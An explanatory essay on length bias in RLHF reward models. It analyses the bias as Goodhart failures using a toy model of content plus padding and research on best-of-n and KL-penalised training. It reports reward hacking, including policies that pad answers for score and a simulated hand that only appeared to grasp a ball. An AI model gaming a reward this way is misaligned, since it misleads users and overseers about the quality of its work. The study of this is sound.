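# Why reward models favour longer answers: length bias as a mixture of Goodhart failures

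## Reward models, answer length and Goodhart's law

Length bias is the tendency to score an answer higher because it is longer, beyond what its content merits. Both human judges and the automatic scores used to train chat assistants show this bias. Developers usually train these assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a scoring model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on what happens when developers correct one such bias at a time, traces the link between score and length, independent of content quality, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. It also notes that longer answers are overrepresented among the answers people preferred in the training data.

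Researchers generally agree that reward models favour longer answers, but the reason is less clear. Several different mechanisms would produce the same pattern, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Telling them apart requires understanding how choices between answers become a score, how training raises that score, and how the score can stop tracking what it is meant to measure.

### From choices to a score

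An assistant starts out as a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Developers then train it on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good examples are expensive and that qualities such as tone or safety rarely come down to one correct response that a model could copy. They add that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers also collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater preferred.

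The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, more cautious and many times longer, but the label doesn't record which of these differences led to that choice.

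A reward model turns a pile of such labels into a score. Developers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that gives a single number, and adjust the whole until preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. The link between numbers and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

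P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that raters pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper that used the formula to learn a reward from people's choices between short video clips, compared it to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

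Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Training does this by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

How length affects the score is easiest to see in a simplified case where only the last layer of the reward model is adjustable, so the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Liu and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fitting is then ordinary logistic regression on the *difference* between two answers' features. None of the thousands of features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model) is labelled "length", but some combination of them can track it. If the longer answer wins more often than the other features account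 for, the regression puts positive weight on that combination, whatever the reason for the wins.

### Raising the score

Developers use a reward model to improve the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution over answers to each prompt. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, does this without training the language model further. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to text, described the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

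The standard measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the old. For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can overstate the divergence, giving cases where the exact value levels off while the formula keeps rising with n.

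Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for years usually one named PPO) nudges the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy. Left to run, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, into odd text that happens to score well. So developers subtract a KL penalty and maximize

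average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Most RLHF implementations still include some version of the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a regularly updated textbook with the same title as the survey.

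Lambert derives an exact solution to the penalized problem. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty therefore lets small scoring quirks, such as a slight bonus for length, dominate what the policy writes.

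In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping in their experiments. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model, but did not improve the answers at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measured quantity that developers optimize in place of the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which doesn't distinguish between the ways a measure can fail. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) separates four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim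 and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more formally.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. When the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the cases with the highest proxy values favours both high goal values and large positive errors, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. The players will be better than average, since height helps, but not as good as their height suggests. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is the most benign of the four types because the case with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

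Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the proxy. If the goal causes the proxy, or something else causes both, then raising the proxy by other means doesn't change the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several versions by which variable is changed. In the most direct, which they call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure itself, as when a teacher raises grades without the pupils learning any more. Padding is similar because it makes an answer longer by adding text that doesn't improve it.

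Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the ordinary relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. The relation can fail because it was only ever an approximation, as when a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because a different process takes over past some threshold. If proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), the relation holds even at the extremes, though the regressional shortfall remains.

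Adversarial Goodhart, the last of the four, requires a second party with its own aims, such as an aspiring player who lies about his height to a team that recruits by height. Length bias can arise without one. Gao and colleagues also set this mechanism aside, because they considered the models they were studying in 2022 too weak to carry out adversarial strategies.

These definitions depend on a distinction between selection and intervention. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal account, selection means setting a threshold and keeping only the cases whose proxy value exceeds it, without changing the cases themselves. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, but causal failure requires an intervention that changes a variable. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this distinction as a test for causal Goodhart, which goes away if one samples a case with a high proxy value instead of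 making the value high.

Suppose a teacher with thirty essays reads only the longest. If well-prepared students write more, that essay will probably be one of the better ones, so the rule works despite being crude. If the teacher then announces a minimum of 2,000 words, students can reach it with filler, and length becomes a poor indicator of quality. Best-of-n resembles the first case because it chooses among answers that already exist. Reinforcement learning is harder to place, and the causal explanation of length bias depends on which case it resembles more.

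### One example, two diagnoses

Gao and colleagues related their experiments to the four types of Goodhart failure and used answer length as an example of two of them.

In the hypothetical example of extremal Goodhart, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model scores length as good without limit. Training then pushes answers past the lengths in the data, to a point where extra length no longer improves them. In the example of causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated because informative answers tend to be both long and good. The reward model learns length as a feature, and optimization produces longer answers that are no better. The problem was not purely hypothetical, as a footnote reports that optimized policies in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

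The causal version does not quite fit Garrabrant's definition. Gao and colleagues describe *selecting* on length, but if informativeness increases both length and quality, choosing the longer of two existing answers does tend to yield the more informative one. The problem arises when something makes answers longer without making them more informative.

These two explanations are compatible. Length could accompany quality without causing it in the data that raters saw (causal Goodhart), and the relation could also fail at lengths they never saw (extremal). Length could also be a real but noisy sign of quality, so that optimization picks up the noise along with the signal (regressional). Manheim and Garrabrant note that these forms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant add that, roughly, they appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with regressional first, then causal, then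 extremal. A single training run might pass through all three, so it seems more sensible to ask how much each contributes than which one is the true cause.

The type of Goodhart failure matters in practice. If length is only a noisy sign of quality, the longer answer is still the better guess, and the harm comes from overestimating how good it is. If the failure is causal, adding words does not improve an answer at any length. If it is extremal, adding words can help up to a certain length.

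### Two gaps between the score and the reader

RLHF has two goals, matching raters' preferences and serving the reader, which the discussion so far has treated as one. The reward model's score can fail to match what raters prefer, and raters can prefer answers that don't serve the reader best.

The reward model may fail to reproduce the raters' judgement. For example, raters may have preferred thorough answers, while the model learned to score long ones highly. Bradley-Terry training allows this because it fits only the order of preference within each pair. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can minimize the training loss and still differ arbitrarily in magnitude from the true reward.

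The raters' choices may also differ from what serves the reader. A rater in a hurry may mistake a long answer for a careful one. Gao and colleagues cite a case from robotics in which a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball, because this looked like grasping from the rater's viewpoint. Lambert says that preference data for text can likewise put too much weight on sounding supportive or confident, at the expense of accuracy. A reward model that matched such raters exactly would reproduce their errors, so more data of the same kind would not help.

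Much of the evidence on over-optimization concerns only the first gap. Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human labels for their experiments, so they replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. This gave them an exact standard to measure against, but it could not show any gap between labels and human intent, which they name as the main limitation of the work. Other authors measure both gaps at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the true objective as what developers actually want and compares the proxy with that directly. The definition is reasonable, but for length it does not separate a reward model that favours length more than its raters do from raters who themselves favour length too much.

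### A toy model

A small piece of arithmetic helps keep the three failures distinct. Suppose that every answer consists of useful content, c, and padding, p. Measure both in units of 100 tokens and from their averages, so that c = 1 means 100 tokens more content than usual and p = −1 means 100 tokens less padding. Let c and p be independent, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. Length, also measured from its average, is then

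L = c + p,

and quality is the content alone:

V = c.

In this model, padding neither helps nor harms the reader. The raters judge quality correctly, so only the first gap is present.

Now give the reward model one input, the length of the answer, and let its score R be the best estimate of quality that length allows. (A Bradley-Terry fit would rank answers in the same order. Its scale could differ, depending on how consistently the raters choose.) For normal variables the best estimate is a straight line through the averages, with a slope equal to the covariance of quality and length divided by the variance of length. Because c and p are independent, the covariance of c with c + p is just the variance of c, which is 1. The variance of length is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2. So

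R = (1 / 2) × L = 0.5L.

The same ratio, signal variance over total variance, appears in the formula that Gao and colleagues give for noisy proxies. It also follows from symmetry. Content and padding vary equally and independently, so when an answer runs 200 tokens over the average, the best guess is that 100 of those tokens are content and 100 are padding. Such an answer has length L = 2 and score R = 1.

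## The view that length is a noisy sign of quality

The regressional explanation is that longer answers score higher because they are better on average, so a reward model that has learned this is using real information. Giving reasons, covering exceptions and citing evidence all take words, so a thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one. Although it aims to remove length bias, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

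### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest test is to always pick the longer answer without reading the text. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tried this on three preference datasets. The pick matched the label in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and in 59.6% of pairs in Stack, where the labels come from upvotes on answers to technical questions. It matched in 63.1% of pairs in RLCD, where a language model wrote the "preferred" and "rejected" answers under different prompts, such as an instruction to be unhelpful, and nobody rated them.

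These accuracies are only small improvements over chance, but preference labels are hard to predict by any method. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on the same data reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. Picking the longer answer without considering the content therefore achieved between 44% and 50% of the trained models' advantage over chance.

Later work mostly points the same way. In the chatbot votes used in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival (one unit on a natural-log scale) won 13.9 percentage points more often. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found indirect evidence in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They scored answers by their resemblance to human writing, and these scores agreed weakly with the labels in three preference datasets, including WebGPT. Among answers of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or reversed,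 which suggests that length had produced the agreement.

The link is weaker elsewhere. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which chosen answers were only about three words longer on average than rejected ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

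Some of the raw link between length and preference also comes from other things that vary with length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. After accounting for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote each answer, the study found that one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, enough to turn an even contest into 52–48.

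Nearly all of these numbers describe what raters chose, which is evidence about quality only if the raters chose well. The exceptions are RLCD and *JudgmentBench*, a legal benchmark by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose labels come from how the answers were made. For *JudgmentBench*, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three levels of quality, set by the prompt, and asked practising attorneys to compare the results. The longer document was the one meant to be better in 99.3% of pairs. The attorneys preferred the intended one only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended ranking more often than they did. However, a prompt asking for excellent work may simply make a model write more.

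Zilinskas and colleagues compared their vote-based ranking of models with seven capability benchmarks, before and after adjusting for length, formatting and language. If these features only biased the votes, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. Instead, the correlation fell on six of the seven, including from 0.72 to 0.64 on the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is only weak evidence that length carries some information about quality, because the samples are small (10 to 38 models each) and the adjustment covers much more than length.

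### Selection in the toy model

In the toy model, where length is content plus padding (L = c + p), the regressional view is exactly right as long as nobody interferes with the answers. If a model happens to write one answer 2 units longer than another, the longer answer's expected quality is 1 unit higher. The difference in length overstates the gain in quality, but the score R = 0.5L is right on average.

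Best-of-n sampling with this score keeps the longest answer. With n = 16, the longest answer is on average 2.5 units above the mean length, and its score and expected quality are both 1.25. With n = 1,000, it is 4.6 units above the mean, and both its score and expected quality are 2.3. Half of the added length is padding in both cases, but the user still gets a better answer on average as n increases.

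The toy model also helps interpret the percentages above. For normal variables, the longer of two answers has more content with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between length and content. In the toy model, ρ is 1/√2, so this probability is 75%, well above anything in Singhal and colleagues' data. By the same formula, their 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that only about 3 in every 100 extra tokens are content. Their 63.1% would mean about 16 in every 100.

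These estimates assume that the labels contain no errors. Errors pull the agreement rate towards 50% and make length look like a noisier sign of quality than it is. If WebGPT's raters picked the worse answer a quarter of the time, at random, the estimate for that dataset would rise from 3 tokens to about 12. Even then, length looks like a much poorer guide to quality than in the toy model, where the figure is half.

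### The general formula

Gao and colleagues give the general version of this calculation. Let X be the true reward, Z noise that is independent of it, and S = X + Z the proxy. Among answers whose proxy score is s, the expected true reward is

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) + ε.

The first term, E[X], is the average true reward, which is the best guess before seeing any score. The bracket is the amount by which the score exceeds its own average. The fraction shrinks this excess and is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. With no noise, the fraction is 1 and the expected true reward equals the score. With very large noise, it approaches 0 and a high score is almost no evidence of a high true reward. The last term, ε, is an error that vanishes when X and Z are both normal. If X is normal and the noise stays within a narrow band,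 ε is small compared with the noise variance.

Putting in the toy model's values (X = c, Z = p, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and s = 2) gives 0 + 2 × 1/2 = 1, as before.

Since the fraction is always positive, the formula predicts that true quality keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. But in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. They concluded that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure is present, and they thought extremal failure was the main cause.

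### When the noise has heavy tails

One of those assumptions concerns the noise's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If two people's combined height is extraordinary, both are probably tall, but if their combined income is extraordinary, one is probably very rich and the other ordinary. Incomes are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the noise is heavy-tailed like income and quality is distributed like height, an extreme score nearly always comes from extreme noise.

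El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the effect of selecting an ever smaller top fraction of cases by a measure whose noise is independent of the goal. If the noise is normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases fades extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If the noise is exponential and the goal has a maximum, the goal improves up to a point and then stays flat under further selection. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

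Power-law noise, which has a much heavier tail, produces their strong form. As selection gets stricter, the goal rises, then falls back to where it would have been with no selection. This happens because a case that needs a lot of power-law noise to clear the bar usually clears it by a wide margin. Cases with a low goal value need the most noise, so among those that clear the bar, the worst tend to score highest. As a rule of thumb for such noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal is unsafe for picking out less than the top 14%. Best-of-16 is more selective than that, since it keeps only the top 6%.

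Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for a reward that is true utility plus independent error. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of utility, selecting for ever higher reward returns expected utility to its average before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without bound. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the failure in the heavy-tailed case, because some policies can earn enormous reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

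Whether the noise is independent of the goal matters as much as the tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and add a "benign" form, in which the measure no longer distinguishes between the top cases but the goal still rises towards its maximum. They show that normally distributed noise stays benign even when it is correlated with the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the noise. Without that condition, longer answers could be worse on average, if padding varied more than content and tended to replace it. But shorter answers would then win most comparisons, and in the preference data they don't. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case, with large errors associated with low values of the goal, in which selection drives the goal to its minimum.

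### Is the noise in length heavy-tailed?

Answer length can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a model can write only so many tokens. Kwa and colleagues point out that in practice it matters whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed up to that limit. In the French votes, the median answer was 691 tokens long, with a quarter below 380 and a quarter above 1,138. The upper half is more spread out than the lower half, as in a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. But quartiles don't show the shape of the tail. These figures also pool 116 models and every kind of prompt, whereas best-of-n compares one model's answers to a single prompt, whose lengths should vary less.

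The noise that matters is the noise in the score, and the score need not rise linearly with length. If it rises with the logarithm of length, a lognormal tail in length becomes a normal tail in the score. Voters seem to reward extra length less when answers are already long. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a standard deviation of added length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. A reward model fitted to such votes should learn a similar flattening.

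Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. This is weaker evidence about length than it seems, because the samples were either random strings of exactly 1,024 tokens or model-written text of at most 133 tokens, so length could not vary much.

Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to cause much trouble when someone picks among a few dozen ordinary answers. They could cause trouble if the model occasionally gets stuck repeating itself until it hits the length limit, because the longest of a thousand samples might then be one of these repetitive answers.

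A more realistic worry is that selection can fail even when the error is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large for middling answers and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting hard on the score then yields middling answers. Length could easily work like this if writers with a moderate grasp of a subject ramble the most. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

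### What the view predicts

If length matters only as a sign of quality, it should matter less to a judge who can see quality directly. In the toy model, anyone who knows an answer's content learns nothing more from its length. Better reward models should rely less on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' models and 0.31 in *PIKA*. This fits the prediction, although the two studies measured the correlation in different ways on different data. The view also predicts that fresh labels won't remove the shortfall. In Gao and colleagues' scaling law, retraining the reward model partway through does not change the regressional part of the loss.

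Evidence that careful readers reward filler, or that longer answers win without being better, would count against this view. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the first possibility in language models used as judges. It pairs 50 answers with expanded versions that add words but no new facts, and 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Three of the judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they could distinguish answers where length brought substance, but they also favoured the padded versions.

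Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on their attorneys. They left each excellent document unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve attorneys judged 300 of the revised pairs, and the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple calculation from these two rates attributes about two-thirds of its original advantage to length, with a wide margin of error. The rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis, so the drop may not all be bias. But in the original comparisons, the attorneys picked the excellent document no more often when the gap in length was large than when it was small, which would be surprising if they were responding to content that grows with length.

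*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared medical answers that nobody had altered. The winning answers were systematically longer, but preference was associated with worse ratings on the criteria most critical to safety. Safety is only one part of a good medical answer, and the longer answers may have been clearer or more complete.

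## The view that length accompanies quality without causing it

Under the causal explanation, longer answers are better on average, but their length doesn't make them better. In Gao and colleagues' example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so a policy that lengthens its answers in other ways, such as restating the question or adding disclaimers, gains reward without becoming more useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking (raising the score without serving its purpose).

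Much of the case for this view is that padding is easy. A model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed can't supply the date, however much that would raise its score, but it can always add another paragraph.

Covering more points both lengthens an answer and helps it meet more items on a checklist, so length and score can share a cause even without a preference-trained reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which developers scored answers against written checklists, and the answers still grew longer. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt. Items that reward the absence of a fault showed no such link with length.

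### Padding in the toy model

In the toy model (L = c + p and V = c), take an average answer, with c = 0 and p = 0, and add 200 tokens of padding:

L = 0 + 2 = 2, R = 0.5 × 2 = 1, V = 0.

The score rises by 1 but quality doesn't change, even though the same reward model scored sampled answers correctly on average.

Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference separates the two cases. E[V | L = 2] = 1 is the expected quality of an answer observed to be 2 units longer than average. E[V | do(L = 2)] = 0 is the expected quality if someone makes an answer that long without changing its content. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that observational data, however much there is, can't in general be used to determine the effect of an intervention.

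Even collecting ratings on the padded answers may not help. Suppose a new policy adds 2 units of padding to everything it writes, and raters compare pairs of its answers. The extra padding cancels within each pair, so the fitted slope is still 1/2 and padding raises the reward as much as before. To lower the slope, raters would have to compare padded answers with unpadded ones. Mixing the two kinds in equal numbers lowers the slope of the best straight-line fit from 1/2 to 1/3.

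Real reward models take the text as input, so they can use more than its length. Fokoué simulated this with a hidden variable that raised both content quality and length. The human preference depended only on content, and the reward model received the length and a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, although length had no effect on the preference.

The weight a reward model puts on length depends on how accurately it measures content. If the toy reward model also had a measurement of content with an error variance of 0.1, its best estimate of quality would put a weight of only 1/12 on length. Two units of padding would then raise the score by 1/6 instead of 1. Reward models that measure content more accurately should therefore be harder to exploit, but some incentive to pad remains as long as their measurements contain any error.

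Fokoué's remedy first subtracts the part that length predicts from both the content measure and the preference, which brings the length weight to about zero. In a linear set-up like this one, it gives content the same weight as ordinary regression, so it amounts to dropping length from the score. That protects against padding but makes the score slightly less accurate on unpadded answers.

### The causal analysis of Shen and colleagues

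*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early causal analysis of length bias. Shen and colleagues used a reward model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" preference data to score 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, then plotted score against the logarithm of length. Longer answers tended to score higher. They call the correlation strong, but the rank correlations they report for three models on the same dataset are modest, at 0.18, 0.26 and 0.39.

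In their causal graph, the reward depends on the useful features of the prompt and answer and on a nuisance variable, z, which stands for length bias. They suggest that z might correlate with the useful features because both have the same causal parent or because annotators lean towards longer answers. They call z itself the confounding factor, although a confounder is usually a common cause of two other variables, which here would be the shared parent.

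If length and quality share a cause, padding wouldn't win over the raters, so a reward model that favours it predicts their preferences incorrectly. If raters like length itself, padding does win them over. The reward model then predicts their preferences correctly, and the failure is that those preferences differ from the reader's.

We can't tell from the plot which is right, because all 4,000 answers were ordinary samples. Even a reward model that scored content perfectly and ignored length would produce an upward slope, with a correlation of 0.71 in the toy model. *CoLD* (2025) studies reward models that grade single steps of a mathematical solution. Its graph has separate arrows from correctness and from length to the score, and it asks, more precisely, how the score would change with length if correctness stayed fixed. It notes that observational data can't answer this directly, which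 is why experiments that rewrite answers matter.

Shen and colleagues' training results are more informative. They trained two reward models jointly, then discarded the smaller one: the large model was meant to learn what people want, and the small one, with noise added to its input, was meant to capture the length bias. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model made the answers of one Alpaca-based policy 34% longer on average. With the large model from the pair, they grew by 14%, and human evaluators preferred the resulting answers 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

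This fits the causal view, since much of the extra length apparently added nothing that the evaluators valued. But they judged only a limited number of answers, and the small model probably learned more than length. In every configuration Shen and colleagues report, it agreed with the preference labels almost as often as the large model did, within a percentage point, so some of the improvement may come from removing other shortcuts.

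### What counts as a causal failure

Gao and colleagues use "causal" to refer to the reason for a correlation, so a common cause is enough for causal Goodhart in their sense, even when the optimizer only selects among answers. They describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, which is the special case of pure noise, and they expected the two to look alike in their experiments.

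Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal Goodhart" for interventions. Their paper covers almost exactly this example under the name "ignored shared cause", in which someone assumes a direct link between metric and goal when both depend on a third variable, X. Under selection, the metric remains a valid proxy while X varies, but it carries no information about the goal once X is fixed. If several answers are equally informative, for example, the longest is just the wordiest. Manheim and Garrabrant class such errors as regressional or extremal. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim writes that a mistaken causal picture that leads to these failures "is not causal Goodhart", which requires an action that changes the causal structure.

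Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) take a view closer to that of Gao and colleagues in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*. They say that learning from data while ignoring its causal structure can make a proxy diverge from the goal, and they list ordinary confounding as the first of three structures where this happens.

The narrower usage seems more helpful for length, because the difference that matters most to a developer is between choosing a longer answer and padding one, and the broader label covers both.

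The narrower usage has its own difficulty, because one padded answer can fall into two of the four categories. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "cobra effect", in which an incentive leads an agent to raise the metric by changing some cause that used to be constant or unobserved. The name comes from a story about a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A policy that learns to pad fits this description well, with the reward model's score as the incentive and padding as the neglected cause. Manheim and Garrabrant file the effect under adversarial Goodhart but also call it a form of causal Goodhart.

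*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes this kind of problem to the definitions. Some of the categories are statistical and one concerns agents, which makes it hard to show that they don't overlap or that they cover every case. The critique also argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because a measure that stays as imperfect as it was hasn't collapsed. On that view, picking the longer of two ordinary answers isn't a Goodhart failure, and one occurs only when training pads answers or pushes them to unfamiliar lengths.

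### Is reinforcement learning an intervention?

Best-of-n sampling counts as selection under any of these definitions. Reinforcement learning looks like intervention because it changes the process that generates the answers, but the theory of KL-penalized training makes that classification less clear.

The exact solution to the penalized problem only reweights answers the starting model could already write. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior (the starting model) on evidence (the reward). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n comes close to the same solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the solution by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, without training a policy. The gold reward followed the same scaling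 pattern as under best-of-n.

In the toy model with β = 0.5, the exact solution raises average content and average padding by 1 unit each. Answers become 2 units longer, and score and quality both rise by 1. A policy that added 2 units of padding and no content would gain the same score, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be 2 instead of 1, so the penalty would cancel the gain. A policy that reached the exact solution would therefore show no causal failure.

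In practice, training may stop well short of this solution. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that studied the penalty. A partly trained policy has changed in whatever way was easiest. If padding responds to training three times as readily as content does, an answer that grows by 2 units gains 1.5 units of padding and 0.5 of content. The score still rises by 1, but quality rises by only 0.5.

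A small experiment, reported in a reply to Garrabrant's LessWrong question *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart?*, suggests that the method of optimization can matter in this way. The experimenters used one small neural network as the true goal and, as the proxy, a second network trained to imitate the first from 50 sampled points. They then used gradient descent to move points towards higher proxy values. These points had lower true values than random points with equal proxy values. Picking the best of 100 random points did not have this effect.

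Training the proxy to match the goal's slopes instead of its values reversed the result. Slopes describe what happens when someone changes the input, which is what we need to know to predict the effect of an intervention. Preference labels on ordinary answers mostly provide information about the goal's values instead. But these were tiny networks with random goals, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the effect.

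The difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n is less consistent in Gao and colleagues' larger experiments. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning initially gave a lower gold score, as the causal view would predict, but later reached a higher peak. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so it may also have scored padding highly, which would hide some of the failure.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski counts gradient descent as selection because it tries many options and only the final one matters. In reinforcement learning, those options are whole policies. On this view, the question is whether policies that write longer answers are also better, and comparing answers from a single policy provides little evidence about that.

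### Garrabrant's test

The test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, whether the failure disappears under sampling, avoids some of this argument over labels. For length, that means comparing sampled answers with padded answers of the same length. In the toy model, an average answer padded to the length of the longest of 16 samples gets the same score as that sample, but its quality stays at 0, while the sampled answer's expected quality is 1.25. If real answers showed no such gap, padding could not be the explanation, and the cause might be the raters or unfamiliar lengths. Singhal and colleagues' comparison with the longest of eight samples provides half of this test.

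Garrabrant proposed the test in 2017 but could not think of a good AI example. Garrabrant thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where causal Goodhart would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it.

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021), a simulated dog prefers to walk in sunshine and can see a barometer with a button that sets the reading to "high" without affecting the weather. When the dog couldn't observe the air pressure itself, an algorithm that learned from a stored record of past behaviour pressed the button in every run, while one that learned only from its current policy never did.

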